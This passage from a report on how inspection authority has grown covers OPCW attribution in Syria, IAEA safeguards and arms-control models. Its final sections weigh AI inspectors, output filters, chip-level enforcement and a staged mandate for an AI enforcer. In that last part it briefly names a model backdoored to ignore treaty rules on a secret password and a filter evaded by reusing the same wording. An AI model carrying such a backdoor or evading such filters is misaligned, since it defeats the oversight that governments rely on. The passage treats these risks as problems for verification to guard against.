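The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for using chemical weapons at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate. Two days later, the mechanism held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and it then ran out. Russia said that the investigators' methods were unsound, but the vetoes also protected an ally from further findings.

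### The vote of June 2018

In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A month later, a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Britain and ten other states asked for a special session of the Conference, where Russia has a vote but no veto. More than 64 members approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The session was the first called at a member's request since 2002, according to a British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

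Britain proposed the text, with 30 co-sponsors. Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each proposed an amendment, but none received more than 23 votes, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). China and Russia withdrew their rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi later withdrew.

The British text passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 71 would have been enough. The opponents included China, Iran, Russia and Syria, but also Botswana, India, the Philippines and South Africa.

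The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) treats Syria differently from every other member. In Syria, the secretariat must identify the perpetrators whenever the Fact-Finding Mission finds that an attack happened or likely happened, unless the joint mechanism has already reported on it. Elsewhere, the new power still depends on consent, because the secretariat can help identify perpetrators only if the state where the attack took place asks.

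### Whether the vote exceeded the convention

Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attributing blame is an important part of that power. Iran said the convention gave the secretariat no right to assign responsibility. Syria called the decision politicised and claimed that its sponsors had used threats to pass it. Opponents maintained that members could grant such a power only by amending the convention.

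The complaint mattered because an amendment needs the support of a majority of all members and fails if any member votes against it. The British proposal would have failed as an amendment, since Syria opposed it and its 82 votes were well short of a majority of the 193 members. The power to attribute attacks could pass only as a decision about how to carry out the existing convention.

The supporters presented it that way. Their text cites Article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope and makes it responsible for reviewing compliance. It also cites a paragraph in the convention's verification annex that requires investigators of an alleged attack to report any information they come across that might identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision repeats the word "origin" in describing what the secretariat should look for.

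The annex only partly supports the decision, because requiring inspectors to report clues they happen to find is different from setting up a team to look for a culprit. States that ratified the convention in the 1990s may not have expected such a team. The IAEA's staff faced a similar objection when they began to evaluate whole states, but they had no similar vote to rely on.

Still, the supporters had the better legal argument. A body that must review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons can hardly do so without asking who used them. Russia also treated a factual finding as a penalty, although UN bodies other than the Security Council regularly investigate who committed atrocities.

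The opponents next tried to block the funding. In October 2018 the budget won 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the required two-thirds of all members. The full Conference then approved it by 99 votes to 27. It also rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review how the decision would be carried out. McLeish also recounts that in April 2018, before the vote, Dutch intelligence officers caught a Russian military intelligence team preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks from nearby.

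### How the investigators reach a finding

The secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and the Assad government refused to let it into Syria. The team relied instead on other governments, witnesses, laboratories, satellite images and material from the Fact-Finding Mission.

Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard, which is well below the one for a criminal conviction.

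The team's fifth report shows how it applies that standard. It concerns an attack on 1 October 2016 in Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town north of Hama. The team considered four scenarios (OPCW, 2026). In two, somebody had staged the scene by planting a chlorine cylinder, either to blame the government for a real chemical release or to support faked videos of casualties. In the other two, somebody had delivered the chemical from the air or by another method.

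The OPCW had kept the cylinder in storage since April 2017. Chemists measured chloride in the corrosion inside it, looked for a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint, and examined how much zinc the brass valve had lost. Other specialists simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to work out how the cylinder could have ended up where it lay. The team engaged nine outside experts in all, none of whom had worked on the case before. It also reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements.

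The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama Airbase had dropped the cylinder, which released chlorine and injured 35 people whom the team could identify by name. The helicopter was operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The public version of the report gives the commander's rank but blacks out the name.

| Report | Attack | Whom the team blamed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
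| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018: chlorine, 43 people killed | Syrian air force, with the Tiger Forces |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015: sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016: chlorine | Syrian air force, with the Tiger Forces |

Some findings are very specific. For the last Ltamenah attack, the team named the aircraft type, the airbase, the brigade and the model of bomb, as reported by al-bab (2020), a website on Arab affairs. The team's finding against Islamic State is evidence against Syria's claim that the whole exercise was political, though one such case does not disprove it.

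The process was slow. The Fact-Finding Mission took more than five years to confirm the Kafr Zeita attack, and the identification team reported four years after that. All seven attacks in the table happened before the June 2018 vote, so the findings cannot show whether the prospect of being named has deterred anyone.

### The suspension of Syria's voting rights

The first report led to a penalty about a year later. If Syria's air force had used sarin in 2017, the country could not have kept its 2013 promise to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration.

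Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. The convention allows this when a member fails to correct a breach after the Council has asked it to. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday.

Reuters (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". Syria remained a member, could still attend meetings and had to meet all its obligations. Losing its vote did not make it cooperate. It continued to deny the attacks and kept the identification team out.

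### After the fall of Assad

Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus, where the new leaders promised full access. A member of the identification team joined the visit and became the first from the team to enter Syria. In September 2025, Syrian officials gave the team documents on the Kafr Zeita attack. Security and transport problems still prevented a visit to the town, though experts thought little evidence would remain there after nine years.

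Inspectors also began to find what the old government had hidden. In May 2026 they discovered dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Syria added weapons, materials and storage sites to its declaration in June. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026). Early in November a team identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

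Members restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although Syria had not met the original conditions. The 2021 decision required the director-general to confirm first that Syria had completed every measure demanded of it. At the end of June, 19 of the secretariat's 26 questions about the Syrian declaration were still open, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Abdulghany, who directs SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

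The Conference had gotten around the condition in November 2025 by deciding that the Executive Council could restore the rights in view of progress made. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that this "does not create any precedent for the future". The members had good reason to be flexible, because the new government was opening sites its predecessor had concealed. But they had also shown that a majority can relax a penalty as well as impose one. The inspections continue, and the director-general estimated that they would need about 12.3 million euros in extra funding in 2027.

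### Naming without punishing

Before 2018 the OPCW could confirm a chemical attack but not name the attacker, so each government could blame whomever it liked. Since then its own staff have named air force units as responsible, and its members have used one of those findings to suspend a state, neither of which Russia could veto.

The team can only establish facts. It cannot assign criminal guilt or formally declare that a state has broken the convention, a decision that remains with the member states. When the team blamed the Syrian air force for Douma, then director-general Fernando Arias said it was "up to the international community to take action", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

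American, British and French forces struck Syrian targets a week after the Douma attack, nearly five years before the team published its conclusion. Their governments relied on their own intelligence. The Security Council did not act on the team's findings because Russia could veto any sanctions.

Syria never joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 China and Russia vetoed a resolution to send the Syrian case there. EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* explains that this left prosecution to national courts. Several European countries allow their courts to try serious international crimes committed abroad, and investigators in France, Germany and Sweden have looked into chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares case files for such trials.

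Syrian courts may now try some of the suspects. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors should bring chemical weapons charges only where they can identify a specific incident and evidence. Prosecutors can use the team's reports to identify an airbase or a unit, but a court would still have to establish what a particular officer ordered or knew.

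## What drove and limited expansion across the cases

The 2018 OPCW vote is the only expansion in the table below that a majority imposed on the state it mainly concerned. In the other cases, the inspected states had to agree, or IAEA staff relied on agreements states had already signed.

| Case | Trigger | New authority | Who agreed | Given in exchange | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards, 1971 | The NPT of 1968 | Scope: all peaceful nuclear material | A drafting committee, then each state | Narrower routine access; nuclear technology | Mostly, but North Korea left and Iran bars access to bombed sites |
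| Supply conditions, 1978–2011 | India's test; Iraq | Scope, later access | Suppliers by consensus, then each buyer | Reactors, fuel and technology | In part; India obtained a waiver |
| Stockholm, 1986 | New Soviet leaders | Access: short visits to exercise areas | 35 states | Reciprocal visits; military installations stayed closed | Yes at first; the Vienna Document replaced it in 1990 and kept inspection |
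| INF Treaty, 1987 | New Soviet leaders | Access and information at missile sites | Two superpowers and the European states hosting their missiles | Reciprocal inspection; removal of missiles | Inspections ended on schedule in 2001 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | End of the Cold War | Access and information from the air | About two dozen states | Reciprocal flights; limits on sensors | For 32 members; the United States and Russia left |
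| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Iraq; North Korea | Information, and access beyond declared plants | The IAEA's Board, then each state | Shorter reporting lists; lighter routine checks | Where states ratified it |
| State-level concept, 2004–2014 | Lessons of Iraq | Judgement: the state as a whole | IAEA staff; the Board took note | Written limits on what staff may consider | Yes |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Sanctions and negotiation | Access and information; a veto-proof return of sanctions | Iran, six powers and the EU | Sanctions relief | Five years |
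| OPCW, 2018 | Attacks in Syria and Salisbury | Judgement: naming attackers | 82 members against 24 | Nothing | Yes |

### Trust and skill from routine work

Inspection authority might grow because inspectors do a small job well, so governments lose their fear of them and the next step looks less risky. The 2005 revision of the small quantities protocol fits this account best. IAEA staff pointed out the weakness in the old text, and the Board changed it four months later without waiting for a country to abuse it. Mayhew, in *Proactive or Reactive*, credits the change to a clear proposal and thorough consultation. Even here an earlier shock played a part, since Iraq had shown that amounts of material below the protocol's limits could be useful in weapons work.

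Routine work also gave governments methods they could use when they wanted them. The IAEA spent 1991 to 1996 on legal studies, technical analysis and field trials. When a committee met in July 1996 to negotiate the Additional Protocol, it already had a complete draft, and it finished in nine months.

But technical expertise can also go unused. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts in the Trilateral Initiative developed equipment that could confirm key features of weapons plutonium without showing inspectors any secret data. Political interest then faded, and no treaty has used such a system, according to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*.

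The evidence that growing trust drove expansion is weaker than the evidence that growing skill did. Moscow accepted missile inspections in principle before any inspections had taken place under the Stockholm rules. Brazil has had decades of satisfactory inspections and still refuses the Additional Protocol. Mayhew and colleagues argue that rivals do not need to trust each other to verify, because they use verification when trust is missing.

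### Shocks and bargains

Shocks explain the timing of most large steps. India's test prompted the first common supply rules, and Iraq's hidden programme prompted both stricter rules and the Additional Protocol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks as signs that a grave threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly.

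The Iraq case was not enough by itself to produce the protocol. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, also credit support from the highest level of the American government and Iraq's inability, after its defeat in war, to influence the talks. They think the protocol would have failed if the five nuclear-weapon states had not agreed to accept some of the measures themselves. China and Russia accepted only measures concerning their dealings with states without nuclear weapons, but this partly addressed the complaint of unequal treatment that India had first made in the 1950s.

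Other shocks produced no new authority. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted running a network that sold nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special IAEA committee on safeguards. It met from 2005 to 2007 but agreed on no recommendations. Mayhew blames the committee's vague mandate, anger at the slow pace of nuclear disarmament and the American invasion of Iraq. The discovery of North Korea's undeclared plutonium did not get inspectors into the two suspected waste sites either.

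Changes of leadership work differently from disasters. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which draws on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues that new leaders or public unrest in a country make other governments less sure of their assumptions about it. A government that had expected its rival to cheat may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. One that had relied on an informal understanding may want a written agreement with light monitoring. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Vaynman thinks such doubts probably helped the INF Treaty.

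This explanation fits the Soviet cases better than growing trust does. It explains the IAEA's rules less well, because dozens of governments adopted them together without any common change of leadership. Overall, shocks and bargains best explain when authority grew, while routine work often determined which measures were ready for governments to adopt.

### Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal

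Neither explanation accounts for how much inspection a state can safely accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this as a bargain between a host state, which might secretly arm, and an inspecting state. Inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack the host or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

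The model runs over many periods, and peace is worth 1 to the two states together in each. The host will not cheat if:

**δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k**

- **τ** is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded.
- **λ** is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period.
- **k** is what the attempt costs the host.
- **G** is how much better off the host would be newly armed than caught and punished.
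- **S** is what the two states together save by avoiding that punishment, and so the largest reward the host can lose.
- **δ**, which is below 1, is the weight the states give to the next period compared with the present one.

The left side is the reward the host expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 4 and k is 0.05. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring needs to detect only about 8 per cent of unfinished attempts. If that chance rises to 30 per cent and the other values stay the same, monitoring needs to detect about 39 per cent of them.

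The deal must also be safe for the host:

**1 + δ × W(τ) − k + δ × [λ × N + (1 − λ) × C] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)**

W(τ) is what the inspecting state would get from a conflict after seeing what inspection reveals, so it may rise as τ rises. N is what the host would get from a conflict once newly armed. C is what the host would get if it shut the inspectors out and then failed to arm. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal, and the right side is the total value of lasting peace. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits of peace can satisfy both states.

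The first inequality sets a minimum for τ and the second sets a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The INF Treaty met the condition at the second attempt. Satellites could not reliably follow missiles on mobile launchers, so a ban needed inspectors. In the 1980–1983 talks, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which would have exposed other weapons and factories on both sides. From 1986 it asked for much less. It sought access to only one production plant, for example, and proposed a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Exposing these might embarrass the Soviet Union but would be of little military use to the United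 States.

Iraq after 1991 is the failed case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the UN inspectors whom the Security Council had imposed on it. The United States was trying to help opponents of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The most important places to inspect included Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work and also protected him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would therefore have helped his enemies find him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the dispute contributed to the war of 2003.

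### Later tests and objections

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tested the argument on 24 military technologies. It rated each on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology for other purposes. States reached almost no agreements where military use was hard to recognise and the technology was widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Civilian and military nuclear work are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn less about a state's other military and industrial activities. That helps explain why so many states could accept IAEA inspections. The test is broad, but one of the two researchers also helped devise the theory, and the ratings rest on their own case studies.

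*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to raise another objection, that politicians decide how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents have so much power only because inspections thorough enough to satisfy them would be too dangerous for the other side. This is less convincing for 1963, when both governments had accepted some inspections and were haggling over the number.

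In the INF case, too, the model is hard to separate from the change in Soviet leadership. The missiles were much the same in 1987 as in 1983. The American proposal had become less intrusive, but new Soviet leaders had also decided that inspection was less dangerous than their predecessors believed. The condition explains why a deal became possible, but not why Moscow revised its estimate of the danger when it did.

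An international inspectorate should make the problem easier, because it can report only whether a state complies. Coe and Vaynman accept that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep out spies. Iran's fear that its enemies would obtain what it told the IAEA is a recent example of this problem.

### What states demanded in return

States often accepted more inspection in one respect only after limiting it in another. The NPT agreements covered far more material than earlier ones but confined routine visits to strategic points. In the talks on the Additional Protocol, governments with large nuclear industries wanted to limit costs. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the final text requires routine reports only of exports, with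 no systematic verification, and omits equipment with non-nuclear uses from its lists.

Coe and Vaynman's model may explain why such trades are common. A limit on where inspectors go or what their instruments record reduces what they can learn about unrelated secrets, which makes it safer for the host to let them cover more. The Iran deal, for example, provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but no regular inspection of military bases.

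Swipe sampling at declared plants and the power to name chemical attackers were exceptions, because the inspectorates gave up nothing on other dimensions to get them. Existing agreements gave a legal basis for both changes, so no government could demand a concession in return for signing a new one.

### Findings without force

The model depends on the assumption that a cheater who is caught will be punished. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, objects that the US government is usually reluctant to act on known violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The 1993 North Korean case supports this objection, because the Security Council imposed no penalty despite sound evidence. Even excellent monitoring will not deter a government that expects to go unpunished.

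None of the inspectorates in these cases gained the power to punish a state or force entry. Governments imposed the penalties that did follow. OPCW members suspended Syria's vote, and the participants in the Iran deal, not the IAEA, could bring back sanctions. In Iraq after 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors unusually wide rights, but they relied on its sanctions and the threat of American force.

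Inspectorates have gained more influence over judgements about compliance. The IAEA can withhold a favourable conclusion about a state, and the OPCW's investigators can name an air force unit as responsible for a chemical attack. Either step can start a process that leads to penalties, but member states still decide whether to impose them.

### How far the histories are ratchets

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the Iran deal at 48.82. None of the four is still in operation. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose, so small differences between them mean little. But most of the strongest systems were bargains between rivals of similar power, each able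 to demand as much as it gave, and these bargains ended when one side no longer wanted them.

States have sometimes cut back verification for reasons other than a dispute. Mayhew and colleagues report that Russia and the United States chose not to extend START I mainly because its inspections cost too much, and negotiated a lighter system for New START. The arms reduction treaty they signed in 2002 relied on START I for verification. So when START I expired in December 2009, they had no right to inspect each other's strategic forces until New START took effect in 2011.

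The ratchet model fits best where states have ratified an agreement of indefinite length and a permanent agency carries it out. Some comprehensive safeguards agreements have been in force for more than fifty years. Ratified Additional Protocols have also lasted, whereas Iran applied its protocol only provisionally and stopped twice. A government that wants to end its comprehensive safeguards lawfully has to leave the NPT, which would alarm its neighbours and could cut off its nuclear supplies. A determined government can still escape safeguards, as North Korea did.

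Many of the INF Treaty's inspection methods outlived it because the START treaties reused them. This continuity may not last. Mayhew and colleagues warn that experienced negotiators may leave without passing on their knowledge if there are no new treaties on which to train their successors.

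## Proposals to give AI systems verification and enforcement roles in steps

Several researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI", an agency whose human inspectors would check how companies and governments develop AI. Other proposals would have AI systems do the inspecting, or would build a treaty's rules into the AI systems that governments use. The published step-by-step plans are for human inspectors. No one appears to have published a full plan for giving an AI enforcer more power as it builds a track record, though parts of such a plan exist.

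### Plans for an IAEA for AI

In mid-2023 the Pope, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and a number of academics, companies and governments called for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies to the main criticisms: that governments disagree about the risks, that AI is software and not a physical material, and that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield's best reply, to the criticism about software, is that training the most advanced models takes huge data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

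Belfield's plan has five phases. National AI safety institutes test the newest models, then set up ways to share data and methods. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits. An international agency then checks whether companies meet the standards, at first by reading what they publish and later by monitoring their chips remotely. The agency tries out inspections of data centres only in the last phase, perhaps examining a few randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

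In one form of remote monitoring, the agency would send a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The agency would learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

To encourage states to join, exporters would sell the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, much as nuclear suppliers demand comprehensive safeguards. Belfield thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. Such an agency could align the allies' rules, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other's AI projects.

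Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with those two countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. Their draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They describe six stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

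| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification |
| 2 | They exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect, with inspectors in data centres |
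| 5 | Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely |

The early stages follow a familiar pattern. European states promised to give notice of large military exercises in 1975 and accepted inspection of them in 1986. AI may not allow that much time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only a hundredth as many after a little over four years:

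10²⁴ ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10²²

The draft restricts research on better training methods to keep its limits meaningful, because such methods could let developers train an AI system without any monitoring. It allows quick changes to technical rules, subject to a veto by a council whose first members are the United States and China. The IAEA took fourteen years from its founding to produce a model agreement for inspecting whole states.

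Belfield expects early institutions to create their own pressure to close loopholes. The IAEA's history only partly supports this, because outside shocks prompted most of the large changes.

### AI systems that inspect

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the world already has millions of AI chips, too many for human inspectors to examine closely and often. A human inspector who studies a rival's military software could also reveal its secrets later, whereas both sides can confirm that a computer's memory is blank.

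Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal is that inspection has to expose cheating without revealing too much else. An AI inspector that examined secret data and released only a verdict could help meet that condition by making cheating easier to detect while giving the inspecting state little of military value.

Suppose country A wants to check that country B has not trained an AI model on forbidden data about biological weapons. The design by Harack and colleagues would work roughly like this:

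1. Both countries inspect the hardware in B's data centre. While B trains the model, equipment there sends A a stream of "cryptographic commitments", short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. B later sends an encrypted record of the training to a neutral data centre, which both countries have helped to build and guard.
3. Software there compares the record with the codes, so B cannot substitute a harmless record.
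4. A's tests run on the record. B can review the test software beforehand but cannot see the confidential test material.
5. Both countries receive the results, and the neutral centre deletes the record.

The tests could include a specialised AI system that analyses text or video. Harack and colleagues discuss keeping people in reserve in case an automated check finds a problem or one side disputes the result. A human assessor could send out only one bit per judgement, a yes or a no. In the most sensitive cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years so that they could not pass on what they had seen.

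Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. But they knew of no robust public solution to the security problems of a neutral data centre, which would be an obvious target for spies.

The design also covers only declared data centres, as material accountancy covers only declared nuclear material. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues suggest satellite and infrared images, information from equipment suppliers, and inspections during construction to rule out secret rooms.

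In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar AI inspector, an "Evaluation Bot" that works on sensitive data and releases only a non-sensitive result. They estimate that it would take one to four years to develop, but warn that a model capable enough for some of these tasks might not be trustworthy.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a filter that one country would write and another would have to run on everything its AI systems receive and produce. The filter could send back only "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could examine whatever the filter flagged, using computers cut off from outside networks. They consider some check of this kind critical, because the filter will make mistakes.

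Such a filter could miss most forbidden queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many of them. If it flags 5 per cent of forbidden queries, the chance that it flags at least one in a hundred is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent

The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated, but a developer who found wording that got past the filter once could use the same wording a hundred times.

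### Chips and agents that apply the rules

An AI inspector would produce evidence or a verdict, and governments would still choose the response. Some proposals automate the response as well.

One proposal uses "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are secure processors, sealed in with AI chips, that can check or restrict what the chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements that use these devices only for verification from agreements that would use them to enforce international rules. Under a verification-only agreement, a state that discovers a breach has to retaliate in some other way, for example by ceasing to comply itself.

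Harack and colleagues also discuss chips that run only with a licence from a remote system. If a rival controlled the licences, a country that left the agreement could lose the use of its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention mutual "killswitches" as another option but leave them out of their draft. Either device would enforce an agreement more directly than any of the historical inspectorates could, and would not need AI to do so.

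*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty rules into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent would follow its government's instructions except where they would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, for instance, the agent would not carry out an order to attack one. It would not inspect or punish other countries. The proposal is meant to let governments make credible promises about their agents without letting rivals monitor how they use them. The government would remain legally responsible for what its agents did.

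A rival would still need proof that the government was using treaty-following agents. Scher and Thiergart, who discuss a similar idea, warn that a developer could train a model to ignore the rule when given a secret password, or could retrain the model later. Inspectors would probably have to check for this by re-running parts of the training and confirming that the model in use was the one they had checked. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take "1–100?" years to make the approach work. If it did work, checking one model could assure the rival about millions of later decisions.

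In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go much further. They argue that AI systems as capable as people could run an institution that upheld a fixed set of goals, including the terms of an agreement, for millions of years. The institution could store many copies of its original AI systems and consult them whenever the meaning of a rule was in doubt. The three assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. They ask whether such an institution could last, but do not explain how it might earn its powers in steps.

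### A mandate that grows with the record

Harack and colleagues come closest to a staged approach. They suggest that rivals could gradually move more of their computing into neutral data centres at the same pace. This would put more hardware under shared control but would not give an AI system more authority.

The best argument for a staged mandate is that governments can test an AI system far more thoroughly than they can test a human inspector. They can run a fixed version of the system through thousands of staged violations before its first assignment, which they cannot do with a person. Rival governments can run the same tests separately and compare the results. The Open Skies Treaty widened members' rights on a date fixed in advance, whereas each new power for an AI system would depend on its performance.

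| Step | What the system may do | What people still do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort evidence | Select the images and records that inspectors should examine | Draw all conclusions and check a sample of the rejected material | It finds staged violations at least as often as human reviewers do |
| 2. Measure | Report a quantity, such as the computing used in a data centre | Decide what the figure means | Its figures match those from independent instruments, including in rival countries |
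| 3. Issue findings | Report a probable breach, with the evidence for it | Confirm or reject the finding and choose the response | It makes few errors on staged cases, including cases that experts designed to fool it |
| 4. Start a provisional measure | Impose a brief restriction that is easy to undo | Cancel the restriction or extend it | Nearly all its alarms are correct, and drills show that people cancel wrongful measures in time |
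| 5. Act alone | Impose a consequence that the treaty specifies | Audit its decisions and, if necessary, withdraw its powers | Reviewers have almost never had to reverse its provisional measures |

The IAEA's use of machine learning to pick out surveillance images is already an example of step 1. At step 3, the system would have a role like that of the OPCW's investigators, who can name an attacker but leave the response to member states. Governments would probably want something in return for accepting that role. They might let the system see more of their data if it released less to other countries, a trade like the one behind the NPT safeguards of 1971.

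The tests would have to be large. A system that misses 1 per cent of violations has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The system would therefore have to catch about 300 staged violations without a miss for testers to be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate was below 1 per cent. Real cases could not supply this evidence, since IAEA staff reported only eight states for violations in the agency's first 58 years. Most of the evidence would have to come from staged cases, which would cover only the ways of cheating that testers could imagine a government using.

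### Why most alarms would be false

An AI system needs to be much more accurate to impose penalties than to refer cases to people. Suppose a system makes 10,000 checks a year, 10 of which involve real violations. If it detects 99 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the compliant cases, it will flag about 10 real violations and about 100 compliant cases.

Correct alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

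False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Share of alarms that are correct: 9.9 ÷ 109.8 ≈ 9 per cent

The system is right in 99 per cent of its checks, but about 91 per cent of its alarms are false because compliant cases outnumber violations by 999 to 1.

This would be a good result for a system that refers cases to people. Inspectors would examine about 110 cases instead of 10,000, and those 110 would include nearly all the violations. If each case took two working days, one inspector could do the work in about a year. A state flagged in error would have to answer some questions.

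If the same system imposed penalties, it would punish about 100 compliant cases a year along with 10 real violations. Governments would have good reason to leave such an agreement, and inspection depends on their consent.

A quick human review would not be enough to justify penalties either. If reviewers judged 95 per cent of the flagged cases correctly, they would confirm about 9.4 real violations and 5 false alarms, so about a third of the confirmed cases would still be wrong. A serious accusation needs a longer investigation, like the OPCW's.

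For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 9,000 compliant cases, instead of one in 100. One way to achieve this is to require two systems to agree. If each had the original error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would produce about 9.8 correct alarms and 1 false one a year. But two models trained on similar data could easily wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent activity, which would make the second much less useful.

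### From provisional measures to acting alone

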